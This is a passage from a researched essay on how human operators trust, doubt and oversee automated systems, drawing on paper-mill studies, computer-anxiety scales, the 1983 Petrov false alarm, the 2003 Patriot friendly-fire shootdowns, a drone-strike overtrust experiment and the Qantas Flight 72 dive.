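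Operators acquired intellective skill in stages. They first had to connect each number with something real, such as a particular tank or valve. Many then began to use the data to understand how parts of the process affected one another, including trends and causes that nobody could have seen or touched. Suppose the screen shows more liquid flowing into a tank than out of it, but the level does not rise. An operator who understands the relationship can tell from the screen alone that one of the three readings is wrong or the tank is leaking. This verification is limited, because it works only if the sensors fail independently and the system displays what they measured.

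Besides correcting errors, experienced operators used the system to solve problems and improve routine operations with little help from supervisors, according to Kirkus Reviews. At one mill, operators could at first see the same cost and price information as their managers, and they used it to make very profitable changes to the process.

As operators became more competent, some felt more certain and in control again. Zuboff thought they had to be able to interpret the data before they could trust it. In her study, as Lee and See summarise it, trust rested first on trial and error, then on understanding how the technology worked, and finally on a leap of faith. Muir had expected much the same order in her simulated pasteurising plant but did not find it. The mill operators were learning a system their jobs depended on, and Zuboff inferred the order from what they told her, so her study can't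 settle the disagreement over Muir's questionnaires.

Lee and See also report that operators who had already worked with computers trusted the automation more and were more willing to accept it. Experience may have taught them how to judge the automation, but people who dislike computers are also less likely to have sought that experience.

Not everyone made the transition. Zuboff expected some people in any organisation to find intellective work too perplexing or stressful. Others could do it but saw no reason to. At one plant, workers argued that their pay should rise with their new responsibilities, and when it didn't, some stopped doing part of the job or ignored the data. A manager who saw only their poor results could easily have mistaken this for fear of the computer.

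The successful operators may also have drawn on their years on the floor. They had seen tanks overflow, so they could tell what the number on the screen meant. A bank manager in Zuboff's 1981 paper complained that new employees, who had never learned the manual procedures, understood banking less well. Bainbridge had the same worry about process plants. If both were right, later operators would be calmer than the men at Piney Wood, because they had no older way of working to lose, but they would not necessarily be better at noticing a false reading.

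### Fear of the managers

A system that records the process also records what the operator does. One mill had an "Overview System" that let managers see operators' performance, and operators wondered how much managers would rely on it. They worried about being second-guessed on their minute-to-minute decisions and ending up with ulcers. One worker told his colleagues that if managers wanted access, the operators would make sure the system didn't work.

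Sabotage of this kind comes from fear of the manager, not doubts about the computer's accuracy. A more accurate sensor should reassure an operator who fears false readings, but it would make this problem worse because it would also give the manager a more exact record of the operator's mistakes.

Some workers saw advantages in being watched. One preferred a foreman's "invisible presence" to a real one because he didn't have to deal with the foreman unless he needed him. *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a critical review of the book, mentions that the overview of performance at the mill kept managers from punishing workers arbitrarily. For that reason, an operator who has done nothing wrong may well prefer to be judged on a record rather than on a supervisor's memory.

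Managers were afraid too. Zuboff found that they felt vulnerable when operators could learn as much about the process as managers knew. One worker thought that management was "afraid to let us learn too much about how this system operates". By restricting what operators could learn, managers also kept them from gaining the skill that would have made the data less alarming. Operators might then withdraw from the work, and managers could take this as proof that their distrust was justified.

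It is therefore hard to tell how much of the distress in the mills came from the computer. Weikert, Persson and colleagues (1993), in *Computerization of the Control Function in a Process Industry*, note that a computerised control room can change operators' mental picture of the process, their ability to control it, the content of their work and their social environment. In Zuboff's mills many of these changed at once, and she had no comparable mills where managers had the same computers but could not use them to monitor staff.

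Her evidence has other limits. The phrase "countless times" gives no number, so a reader cannot tell what share of operators were frightened or for how long. Zuboff chose the quotations, and vivid ones are more likely to get into a book. She nevertheless considered her findings highly representative. When Burton-Jones and his assistants turned her argument into a diagram of causes and effects, they found that workers' apprehension could increase or reduce their engagement with the system, and that growing skill could increase or reduce their apprehension. These opposite effects probably do occur, but a theory that allows both is hard to test. The book's fame adds little support, because 153 of the 186 articles that cited it in nine leading information-systems journals up to 2011 did so only in passing.

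The interviews give good evidence of which fears can occur and how differently people in the same job may react. Finding out how common each fear is would require asking many people the same questions.

### Measuring fear of computers and AI

Psychologists began to measure fear of computers in the 1980s. Heinssen, Glass and Knight published one of the best-known questionnaires, the Computer Anxiety Rating Scale, in *Assessing Computer Anxiety* (1987). People rate how far they agree with each of its 19 statements. Some are about fear of making a mistake, such as destroying a large amount of information by hitting the wrong key. Others are about disliking machines that are smarter than oneself, or becoming dependent on computers and losing some of one's reasoning skills. Positive statements, such as that learning about computers is exciting, are scored in reverse.

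The total score mixes fear with lack of confidence and lack of interest. Someone who finds computers dull scores higher than an enthusiast, even if neither is afraid of them. The operator who was scared of his boiler might score low, because he could be comfortable with a keyboard and still want to hear the fire. No item on the scale covers whether the computer's data is accurate or whether a manager is watching.

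Wang and Wang's Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale (2022) covers more kinds of fear. Its 21 items fall into four groups: learning to use and interact with AI, losing jobs to it, "sociotechnical blindness" and the appearance of humanlike machines. "Sociotechnical blindness" originally meant overlooking the people and institutions behind an AI system, but the items in that group cover fears that AI will be misused, or will get out of control and malfunction.

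Adding these up gives a total that is hard to interpret. Suppose an overseer's only fear is that the system she supervises will malfunction. She agrees strongly with one item, disagrees with the other 20, and gets a total near the bottom of the scale. A colleague who has no doubts about the system but expects it to take his job gets a higher total, because several items cover job loss. The four separate scores are more informative than the total, but even the malfunction item doesn't record whether the respondent is responsible for an AI system or could stop it. Agreement counts the same whether it comes from a member of the public who has read about rogue robots or from someone who watched a system fail that morning.

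The same problem affects the broader idea of alienation from work. A list published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) includes unemployment, loss of control, deskilling and intimidation by the computer's power, but also misplaced trust. A person who trusts a machine too much may feel calm, so measuring her anxiety would not reveal the problem.

Physical measurements of stress avoid the ambiguity of questionnaire items, but they don't show what a person is worried about. Zuboff's 1981 paper cites Swedish research in which office workers who spent most of the day at a screen had more signs of stress, including high blood pressure and high levels of stress hormones, than employees who did not use the computer continuously. Bill collectors in the same paper complained of strain and fatigue because the computer kept sending them new accounts however many they finished. Their strain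 came from the pace of the work, which a more trustworthy computer would not have slowed.

An experiment could separate these causes better than either method. Researchers could give one group of overseers an independent way to check the machine, stop sending a second group's results to their managers, reduce a third group's workload, and leave a fourth group's work unchanged. They could then measure strain in all four groups. If only the independent check reduced strain, the overseers had probably been worried about errors they could not see.

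## Missile crews and false alarms

A paper-mill operator who doubted a number on his screen could pry open a door and look at the equipment. An officer who receives a missile warning cannot check it this way, and if the warning is true, he may not know for certain until the missile lands. In 1983 a Soviet officer correctly disbelieved a warning of nuclear attack. In 2003 American soldiers in Iraq and Kuwait acted on two false warnings from their Patriot air-defence system, and their missiles killed three airmen on their own side. The Soviet officer had more time than the American soldiers, knew different things and would have done a different kind of harm by being wrong, so character alone may not explain why they acted differently.

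### Five missiles on the screen

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Oko satellites. The satellites watched American missile fields for the hot exhaust of a launch. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that Soviet radars could detect warheads only once they had risen above the horizon, which gave the leadership at most about 15 minutes to decide what to do. The Soviet Union had added the satellites that year to extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes. Petrov's centre had to validate each warning before forwarding it to the main early-warning command centre.

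Shortly after midnight the alarm went off. RFE/RL, a broadcaster, reports that Petrov later told the BBC his screen turned bright red. The system reported one launch from the United States, then four more. His orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. The timing made a mistake more dangerous, because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. They said they had taken it for a military plane.

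Petrov decided that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he later said his main reason was that if the United States started a nuclear war, it would launch enough missiles to cripple the Soviet Union, and five could not do that. He also doubted the satellite technology, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual.

If the satellites gave about 30 minutes' warning and the radars about 15, the radars would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes whether or not missiles were coming. Only after that would a lack of radar detections have been evidence of a false alarm. Petrov therefore probably had nothing independent to check the satellite against while he was deciding, and he had to rely on what he knew about the system and about American strategy.

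Forden and colleagues think that sunlight caused the error. At that moment the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, were in line. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it resembled missile exhaust. As different clouds caught the light, the system reported more launches. They inferred this from the geometry and present it as a guess. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same fields from a very different angle, which fits this explanation.

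If they are right, the later reports did little to confirm the first. They came from the same satellite looking at the same place in the same light, so whatever caused the first false report could easily have caused the other four.

Most of what is known about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave long afterwards. The Washington Post reported his story in 1999, as Sweeney notes in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022). The reasons he gave 16 years later may be tidier than his thoughts on the night. Physics Today also says he had a hunch, and Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, writes that he trusted his intuition. A hunch is compatible with his later explanation, since someone who knows a system well may doubt its output before he can say why.

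A different report from Petrov might not have led to a nuclear launch, though popular accounts often imply that it would have. Physics Today says that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated against an American attack, but that doesn't mean it would have fired because of one satellite warning. Forden and colleagues say it is unclear who had the authority to launch at the time. They also think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, because in Petrov's account officers there seem to have been calling him for more information. In that case the General Staff already knew about the alarm, and Petrov's contribution was to tell them not to believe it. Other people would still have had to decide whether to launch, and they could have waited for the radars, but they would have been frightened, with a validated warning and very little time. Petrov reduced the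 risk of war that night, but nobody can say by how much.

### How little an alarm can prove

Petrov's doubts would have been reasonable even with a very good warning system, because nuclear attacks are so rare. As an invented example, suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is one in a million, and the system detects practically every attack but gives a false alarm one night in 1,000. In a million nights there will be about one real attack and about 1,000 false alarms, so when the alarm sounds, the probability of an attack is one in 1,001, or about 0.1%. This probability depends much more on the false alarm rate than on whether the system catches every attack, and a system that missed one attack in 100 would give almost the same figure.

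An officer in September 1983 might well have thought the chance of an attack was much higher than one in a million. The table shows the probability that an alarm is real under different assumptions.

| Chance of attack that night | False alarm one night in 1,000 | False alarm one night in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 1,000,000** | 0.1% | 9% |
| **1 in 10,000** | 9% | 91% |

Such an alarm is probably right if war seems close and the system has an excellent record, so operators should not always ignore it. Petrov's system had been in service for less than a year, so he could not know whether this was such a case.

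His point about the five missiles changes the estimate considerably. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, then seeing five makes the odds of an attack 50 times lower. A probability of 9% would fall to 0.2%, and one of 91% to about 17%. But this reasoning depends on his understanding of American plans. An enemy who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before it could react might start with a few missiles, and would have more reason to do so if Soviet officers were known to dismiss small attacks.

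American officers had dealt with similar alarms a few years earlier at NORAD, the joint United States and Canadian air-defence command. In November 1979, data from a simulated attack got into the live warning system and made the displays show a massive Soviet strike. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced reports of missiles in numbers that made little sense. Both times the officers checked with the satellites and radars and found no missiles. This worked because the errors came from the computers that processed and passed on the data, while the sensors were working properly. Petrov's false alarm came from the sensor, so checking the satellite's data would probably have shown him the same bright lights.

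### What the Patriot crews could see

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. The computer classifies each object that the radar tracks. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew see its conclusions as icons on a screen. They do not see the aircraft or missiles themselves. The computer classified the British aircraft partly by its speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Patriot also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically.

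The system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. As one of the aircraft began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. An icon showed a Patriot crew that such a missile was coming directly towards them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

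The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure. Some failures of that kind produced no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know about it. The battery could in principle have sent a second, unencrypted query, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, but its equipment did not have the codes. (If the whole transponder had lost power, this query would have failed too.)

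The computer had already used the lack of an IFF response in classifying the aircraft as a missile. The crew may have seen the missing response as confirmation, but anyone who did was counting the same evidence twice.

Independent information existed, but it didn't reach the battery. The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for returning aircraft, but the people who wrote those procedures had not allowed for the position of the Patriot batteries. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could contact battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider airspace picture. The board thought that with a better picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF wasn't working.

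FlightGlobal also reports that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Their installation had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, which gave them a new reason to trust it.

### Two accounts of the F/A-18

On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the conclusions of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later another battery reported a missile. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real, and the command centre ordered two missiles fired. The published summary does not explain why the operators mistook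 an aircraft for a much faster missile.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and studied both shootdowns for the Army. His *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a rather different account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before anyone fired, so they kept the launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Then the system showed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers brought to ready, meaning only to prepare, but in automatic mode a launcher that is ready will fire. The interceptor flew towards the false track, found no missile, and its seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead.

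These accounts agree that the crews believed a missile was coming, but disagree about whether anyone at the command centre decided to fire. If Hawley is right, the commanders' extra human check failed because the person doing it either didn't know or forgot what the machine would do next. His account at least offers a cause for the false track. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what went wrong in these incidents.

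The matching reports in Central Command's account are also weaker evidence than they seemed. The same interference may affect two nearby radars of the same type. Even if it doesn't, a battery that knows its neighbour's report is no longer judging independently. Petrov faced the same problem with his five reported launches, although he had only one satellite and no second crew agreeing with him.

### How the Army taught its crews to trust

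The British board found that the Army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and none of the inquiries describes crews who ignored their training. The crews had practised recognising threats in general, but not false alarms or the particular threats from Iraq. The computer's criteria were similarly general, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

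The Defense Science Board considered largely automatic operation suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war. In 30 days Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which the Board rounds to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Some 60 Patriot units potentially had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. The encrypted form of IFF had also performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

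Hawley traces the problem back to the 1980s, when the Army introduced Patriot and told crews not to use the automatic mode because the computer handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage every step. The Army was delighted with the results and came to rely on the automatic mode, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then cut the training and experience of its crews, and the remaining training relied heavily on rote drills. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, operators had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air.

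Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 paper, so he has an interest in concluding that the Army should have listened. But the British board and the Defense Science Board also criticised the emphasis on trusting the system. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Hawley's laboratory found no real surprises in the incidents. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do and what their commanders encouraged. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis combat system and points out that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, so the habit of trusting Patriot did not come from the machine alone.

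The crews' trust in the system served them well against ballistic missiles. They engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of these engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and no missile caused damage or loss of life. The crews also engaged two friendly aircraft, so nine of their 11 engagements, or 82%, were against real missiles. Counting false alarms on which nobody fired would make the system's record worse, but 82% is still far above Petrov's 0.1%.

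The Tornado, however, appeared on the screen as an anti-radiation missile, and the Defense Science Board's published summary mentions no real attack by that kind of missile. A crew could have had good reason to trust Patriot when it identified a ballistic missile and very little reason to trust it when it identified an anti-radiation missile, but their training did not teach them to make that distinction.

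### Time, evidence and the cost of being wrong

Petrov had a strong case for waiting, even though early warning was valuable. Passing on a false warning might have helped start a nuclear war, while dismissing a real one would have deprived the Soviet leadership of about 15 minutes in a war that had already begun. Radars would still have given some warning. If there was a one-in-100 chance that a validated false alarm would lead to a launch, that was a terrible risk to take for the sake of an attack with a probability of 0.1%, in which the missiles would be on their way regardless. Soviet commanders evidently thought the extra minutes were valuable, however, or they would not have built the satellites, and a leadership that lost those minutes might not have survived to respond.

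For the Patriot crew, the two possible mistakes were closer in severity. Holding fire against a real missile could kill the crew and leave the troops they were protecting without a defence, while firing on a friendly aircraft would kill two people. If a real missile would have killed four soldiers, then counting lives alone, the crew should fire whenever the chance that it is real exceeds one in three, since 2 ÷ (2 + 4) = 1/3. That would justify firing on an alarm that is right 82% of the time, but not on one that is right 5% of the time. The crew had about a minute to decide and no figures showing how often their alarm was right.

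The consequences of waiting also differed. Petrov could wait to see whether the radars picked anything up, which would give him independent evidence. The crew that fired on the Tornado would probably have discovered their mistake by waiting too, but if the threat had been real, waiting might have killed them. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18, the launcher was ready in automatic mode, so it would fire unless the crew stopped it.

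Soviet investigators examined Petrov's conduct even though he had been right. He believed that they wanted to make him the scapegoat for flawed hardware, though this too is his own account. The crew that shot down the Tornado had been wrong, but nobody faced discipline. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. In the F/A-18 case, Hawley says that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had readied the launchers, on the grounds that he should have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair hindsight, and Central Command decided against disciplinary action. Clearing people who follow their training is fair, but an officer who looked only at these outcomes might conclude that agreeing with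 the machine was safer for his career.

After the second shootdown, the military overcorrected. The Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Army later accepted that the system could be wrong and began teaching crews to question its classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events were unscripted.

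### Simulated strikes with a random adviser

Time pressure, military training and fear for their own lives could each explain why a Patriot crew would follow the computer. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied people to whom none of these applied. In their first experiment, 135 university students played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight aerial photographs, one at a time, for 0.65 seconds each. Every photograph was marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember, with no time limit, which symbol it had carried.

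After the student answered, a humanlike robot gave its opinion. It had told the student that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was the student's. The robot wasn't analysing the pictures, and it disagreed on half the trials whether or not the student was right. The student then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. Students weren't told during the task whether any answer was correct.

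Students changed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed and almost never when it agreed. In a second experiment, 423 people online changed theirs 67.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. Participants followed the robot at similar rates when deciding whether to fire or hold back.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| **Changed identification when the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
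| **Right after the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| **Strike decision went against own first identification when the robot disagreed** | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The students used some judgement about when to change their answers. They were more likely to keep an answer when it was right, so their accuracy after a disagreement fell to 53.8%, rather than the 46% or so expected if they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often. They were also more likely to keep an answer when they felt confident. Those who kept their answer had rated their confidence at about 66 out of 100, compared with about 49 for those who changed it.

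A humanlike appearance hardly mattered. In the second experiment, people reversed themselves 67.9% of the time for an animated humanoid and 65.1% for a machine that displayed its opinion in a text box. Their opinion of the robot's ability mattered more. They rated it better at the task than themselves, by 3.78 to 2.85 on a five-point scale, and the more capable they considered it relative to themselves, the more often they gave way. Lee and Moray found the same comparison between trust and self-confidence in their pasteurising plant, but these participants had seen no evidence of how well the robot performed.

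Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty, but 12 trials give little basis for that inference. If their errors were independent, a student who is right 72% of the time would disagree with a robot that is right 90% of the time on about four trials in 12, and on six or more trials about 16% of the time. Six disagreements therefore did not prove that the robot was useless. The participants' mistake was to assume from the start that the robot was good, and they had no way to find out that it wasn't.

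The reversal rates should not be applied to soldiers. Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made the task hard enough to leave people unsure, and an easier one would presumably have produced fewer reversals. They stress that remembering a symbol is nothing like real military identification. Their participants said they took the task seriously, but they were not soldiers, they were under little stress, and their mistakes killed nobody. The researchers call for studies with military, police and emergency medical staff. Such people might resist bad advice better because they know more, or follow it more readily because an organisation has taught them to.

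People are also more sceptical about some kinds of advice than others. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, found that participants frequently questioned a robot's moral understanding. One considered it useful for intelligence but did not particularly trust its advice. None of those advised by the robot described following it blindly. But a person can reject a computer's moral advice and still accept its claim that a building contains enemies, and that claim may settle the decision. The finding also relies on participants' written accounts of their own reasoning. Holbrook's participants might have described themselves as equally independent, and only the record of their first and second answers shows how often they gave way.

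## Qantas Flight 72 and loss of control

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth when it dived without any command from its captain, Kevin Sullivan. Unlike Petrov and the Patriot crews, who had to decide whether to believe a warning, Sullivan had already stopped trusting some of his instruments and was flying by hand. When he pulled back on the stick, the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, 12 of them seriously.

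The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the accident to a fault in one data unit and a flaw in the Airbus A330's flight-control software (*In-flight upset*, 2011). Data from the flight recorders show the dive almost second by second. Sullivan's feelings are known mainly from interviews he began giving about nine years after the accident.

### Two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. On an A330 in cruise it is about 2 or 3 degrees. If it becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls, so the flight-control computers lower the nose when the angle passes a set limit.

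Three data units, each with its own sensor, send the aircraft's computers a value for the angle of attack. Airbus designed the computers to average readings 1 and 2, with a filter to catch a bad value in either. Engineers usually take the middle of three readings instead, so that a single wild value has no effect. Airbus avoided that method because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way, and the middle reading would then be one of theirs.

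When one of these two readings differed too much from the middle value, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the reading stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected that data unit for the rest of the flight. After the 1.2 seconds, they took the next average without comparing it with the third reading.

| Fault in reading 1 | What the filter did | Effect on the aircraft |
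|---|---|---|
| **One spike shorter than a second** | Held the last good value until the spike had passed | None |
| **Wrong for more than a second** | Rejected unit 1 and used units 2 and 3 | None |
| **Two short spikes, the second present 1.2 seconds after the first began** | Held the last good value, then accepted the second spike | Possible dive |

On Flight 72, unit 1 repeatedly sent a value of 50.6 degrees, probably because its processor kept labelling the value of one quantity as another. Just before the first dive, the computers averaged 50.6 with the true reading of 2.3 and got about 26 degrees, which would have meant a severe stall. In response, two protective functions together moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, by 10 degrees. Airbus reproduced the movement in a simulation in which the second spike lasted 0.4 seconds beyond the holding period.

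According to the ATSB, Airbus had known that the filter would fail if two units gave similar wrong values at once, and had judged this extremely improbable. Its engineers had not considered that one unit could produce two spikes at an interval that would also make the filter fail.

### What the crew could see

The trouble began at 12:40 local time, two minutes before the dive, when the autopilot disconnected and Sullivan took over. In those two minutes the crew heard at least 22 caution chimes, ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings. A pilot should respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, which makes the aircraft go faster, but to an overspeed warning by slowing down. BatesLine's *The untold story of QF72* (2018) quotes a newspaper feature in which Sullivan exclaims, "That's not right."

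Sullivan could check some of this. The airspeed and altitude on his own display were jumping about, but those on the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, and nothing else suggested that the aircraft was near a stall or flying too fast. He correctly concluded that his display was unreliable and flew by the others. This was a good check because the other instruments had separate sources of data.

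He could not do the same for the dangerous value, the angle of attack, because the A330, like most aircraft, did not display it to the pilots. The crew had correctly identified the false information they could see, but no message before the dive suggested a problem with the flight controls. A fault light was on for the half of unit 1 that tracks the aircraft's motion and position. The other half, which measures the air around the aircraft, was sending the false angles and marking them as valid, and its fault light was off.

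### Why they could not switch it off

The autopilot was already off when the aircraft dived. The crew had tried the second autopilot for 15 seconds and then disconnected it, as their procedure for unreliable airspeed required. But even in manual flight, an A330's stick has no mechanical link to the elevators. It only sends signals to the flight-control computers, including the ones with the flawed filter. While the protective functions were active, the stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. Airbus estimated that this lasted about 1.8 seconds in the first dive and 2.8 seconds in the second.

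Replacing the computer in charge didn't help either. During the first dive, the master computer detected a discrepancy in its own work and gave up the role, and another soon took over. That computer applied the same filter to the same false data, and the second dive came 2 minutes and 41 seconds after the first. Spare computers protect an aircraft if one of them breaks, but not against a design error they all share.

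A button on the overhead panel would have removed the cause by turning off the air-data half of unit 1. Pilots were normally supposed to press it when a particular fault message appeared, but unit 1 had not detected the fault. The message came from unit 3 about half an hour after the first dive, when new messages were scrolling so often that the crew had given up on the display. Sullivan's crew had also called the airline's engineers in Sydney, who could see the fault messages from the ground. The engineers noticed that the messages all involved unit 1, but some of the information conflicted. They suggested turning off one of the flight-control computers, but doing so had no effect on the warnings.

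Airbus soon issued a new one-page procedure. When the same kind of fault occurred on another Qantas A330 on 27 December 2008, the crew followed the procedure and turned off the air-data half of the unit within 28 seconds. Sullivan's crew had no such instructions and so no reason to try this. The December aircraft did not dive, but it might not have dived anyway, because the fault caused a dive only if the spikes happened to come at a particular interval. The aircraft used for Flight 72 had flown with the same fault for about 30 minutes in 2006 without diving.

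### Two seconds as a passenger

Sullivan described the first dive as "violent, without warning" in AIN (2017), an aviation news service. According to the article, he braced himself and pulled the stick almost as far as it would go, but got no response. He then fell back on his training as a US Navy fighter pilot and returned the stick to neutral. "I was basically a passenger at that point," he said.

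The ATSB found from the flight data that the captain's pull on the stick was moderate and about right for the situation. It isn't surprising that he remembered the moment as more extreme than it was. The timing matters more than the force, because the computers' command ended by itself in less than two seconds, and the aircraft would have begun to recover at about the same moment whether he kept pulling or let go. He could not tell from his seat which of his actions had worked, or whether any had.

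The investigation does not support AIN's further claim that only Sullivan's extensive experience kept the aircraft from crashing into the sea. The aircraft lost 690 feet from an altitude of 37,000 feet, and the ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused a worse outcome. Near the ground, the protective functions either did not operate or had a delay longer than such a spike could last. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing. Nobody, including Sullivan, knew this at the time.

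FlyerTalk reports that he later compared the experience to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer refuses an astronaut's order to open a door. Headlines called the automation "psycho", and RealKM (2017) criticised such coverage as strongly emotive. The computers had done what their software prescribed for an aircraft about to stall. The film comparison describes the fault poorly, but it does convey what it is like to be responsible for a machine that no longer responds to commands.

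### Fifty minutes of distrust

Sullivan said the aircraft felt like a hand grenade waiting to go off, according to the NZ Herald. After the second dive he also turned off the automatic thrust control and flew by hand on the standby instruments for the remaining 45 minutes. He chose Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport, and descended cautiously in wide turns. The crew tested the flight controls while still above 10,000 feet.

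The crew's distrust was selective. They stopped relying on the central display of faults and instructions because it no longer gave them useful information, but they kept using the instruments that had stayed steady. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had high specificity, which is hard to maintain just after people have been thrown against the ceiling.

The crew's fear of a third dive was justified for at least part of the descent. Unit 1 kept sending false values until landing, and one of the two protective functions could still have lowered the nose at high speed. The largest spikes on the flight data recorder stopped about ten minutes after the first dive, but the recorder kept only one value in 16, so there may have been others. The crew also mistakenly thought the computers had dropped to their simplest mode, which has no protective functions, when the computers were in an intermediate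 one. If the crew had relied on that diagnosis, they could have decided that the danger was over, but they decided to land as soon as possible.

### Startle, surprise and diagnosis

Psychologists distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is a reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a bang or a violent drop. The muscles tense and the heart races, but the reflex is soon over. Surprise arises when events don't fit what a person expected, and it can last until she finds an explanation. A pilot may therefore still be surprised after she has recovered from the startle, and she has to work out what is wrong while she is frightened and the alarms are sounding.

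Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested the effect of surprise on 18 airline pilots. They used three emergencies that airlines regularly rehearse, and presented each both in the familiar way and unexpectedly. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike to the familiar versions, but when surprised, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly. Routine training had apparently taught them what to do once they knew what was happening, but had given them little practice in recognising it. Reliable automation makes this worse because it leaves pilots few real emergencies to learn from.

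The pilots in this experiment were in no danger, so the results show that surprise can impair diagnosis even without fear of death. The added harm from such fear is difficult to measure, because it would be unethical to make pilots believe they are about to crash.

A lack of information, rather than fear, explains why Sullivan's crew never turned off the air-data half of unit 1. The ATSB judged their responses timely and appropriate, and the engineers in Sydney, who were in no danger, also lacked the necessary information and did not find a remedy. The crew did say that the constant alarms, which they could not silence, distracted them considerably. The certification rules for the A330 had allowed for the possibility that a fault could take away the overseer's ability to deal with it. Their definition of a "hazardous" failure includes one that causes so much distress or work that the crew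 can no longer be relied on to do their job properly.

Sullivan believes similar accidents remain possible because pilots do not train for such emergencies. However, Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* (2025) describes Flight 72 as one of several incidents that led to changes in training, software and hardware to reduce the effects of unexpected events.

### Air France 447

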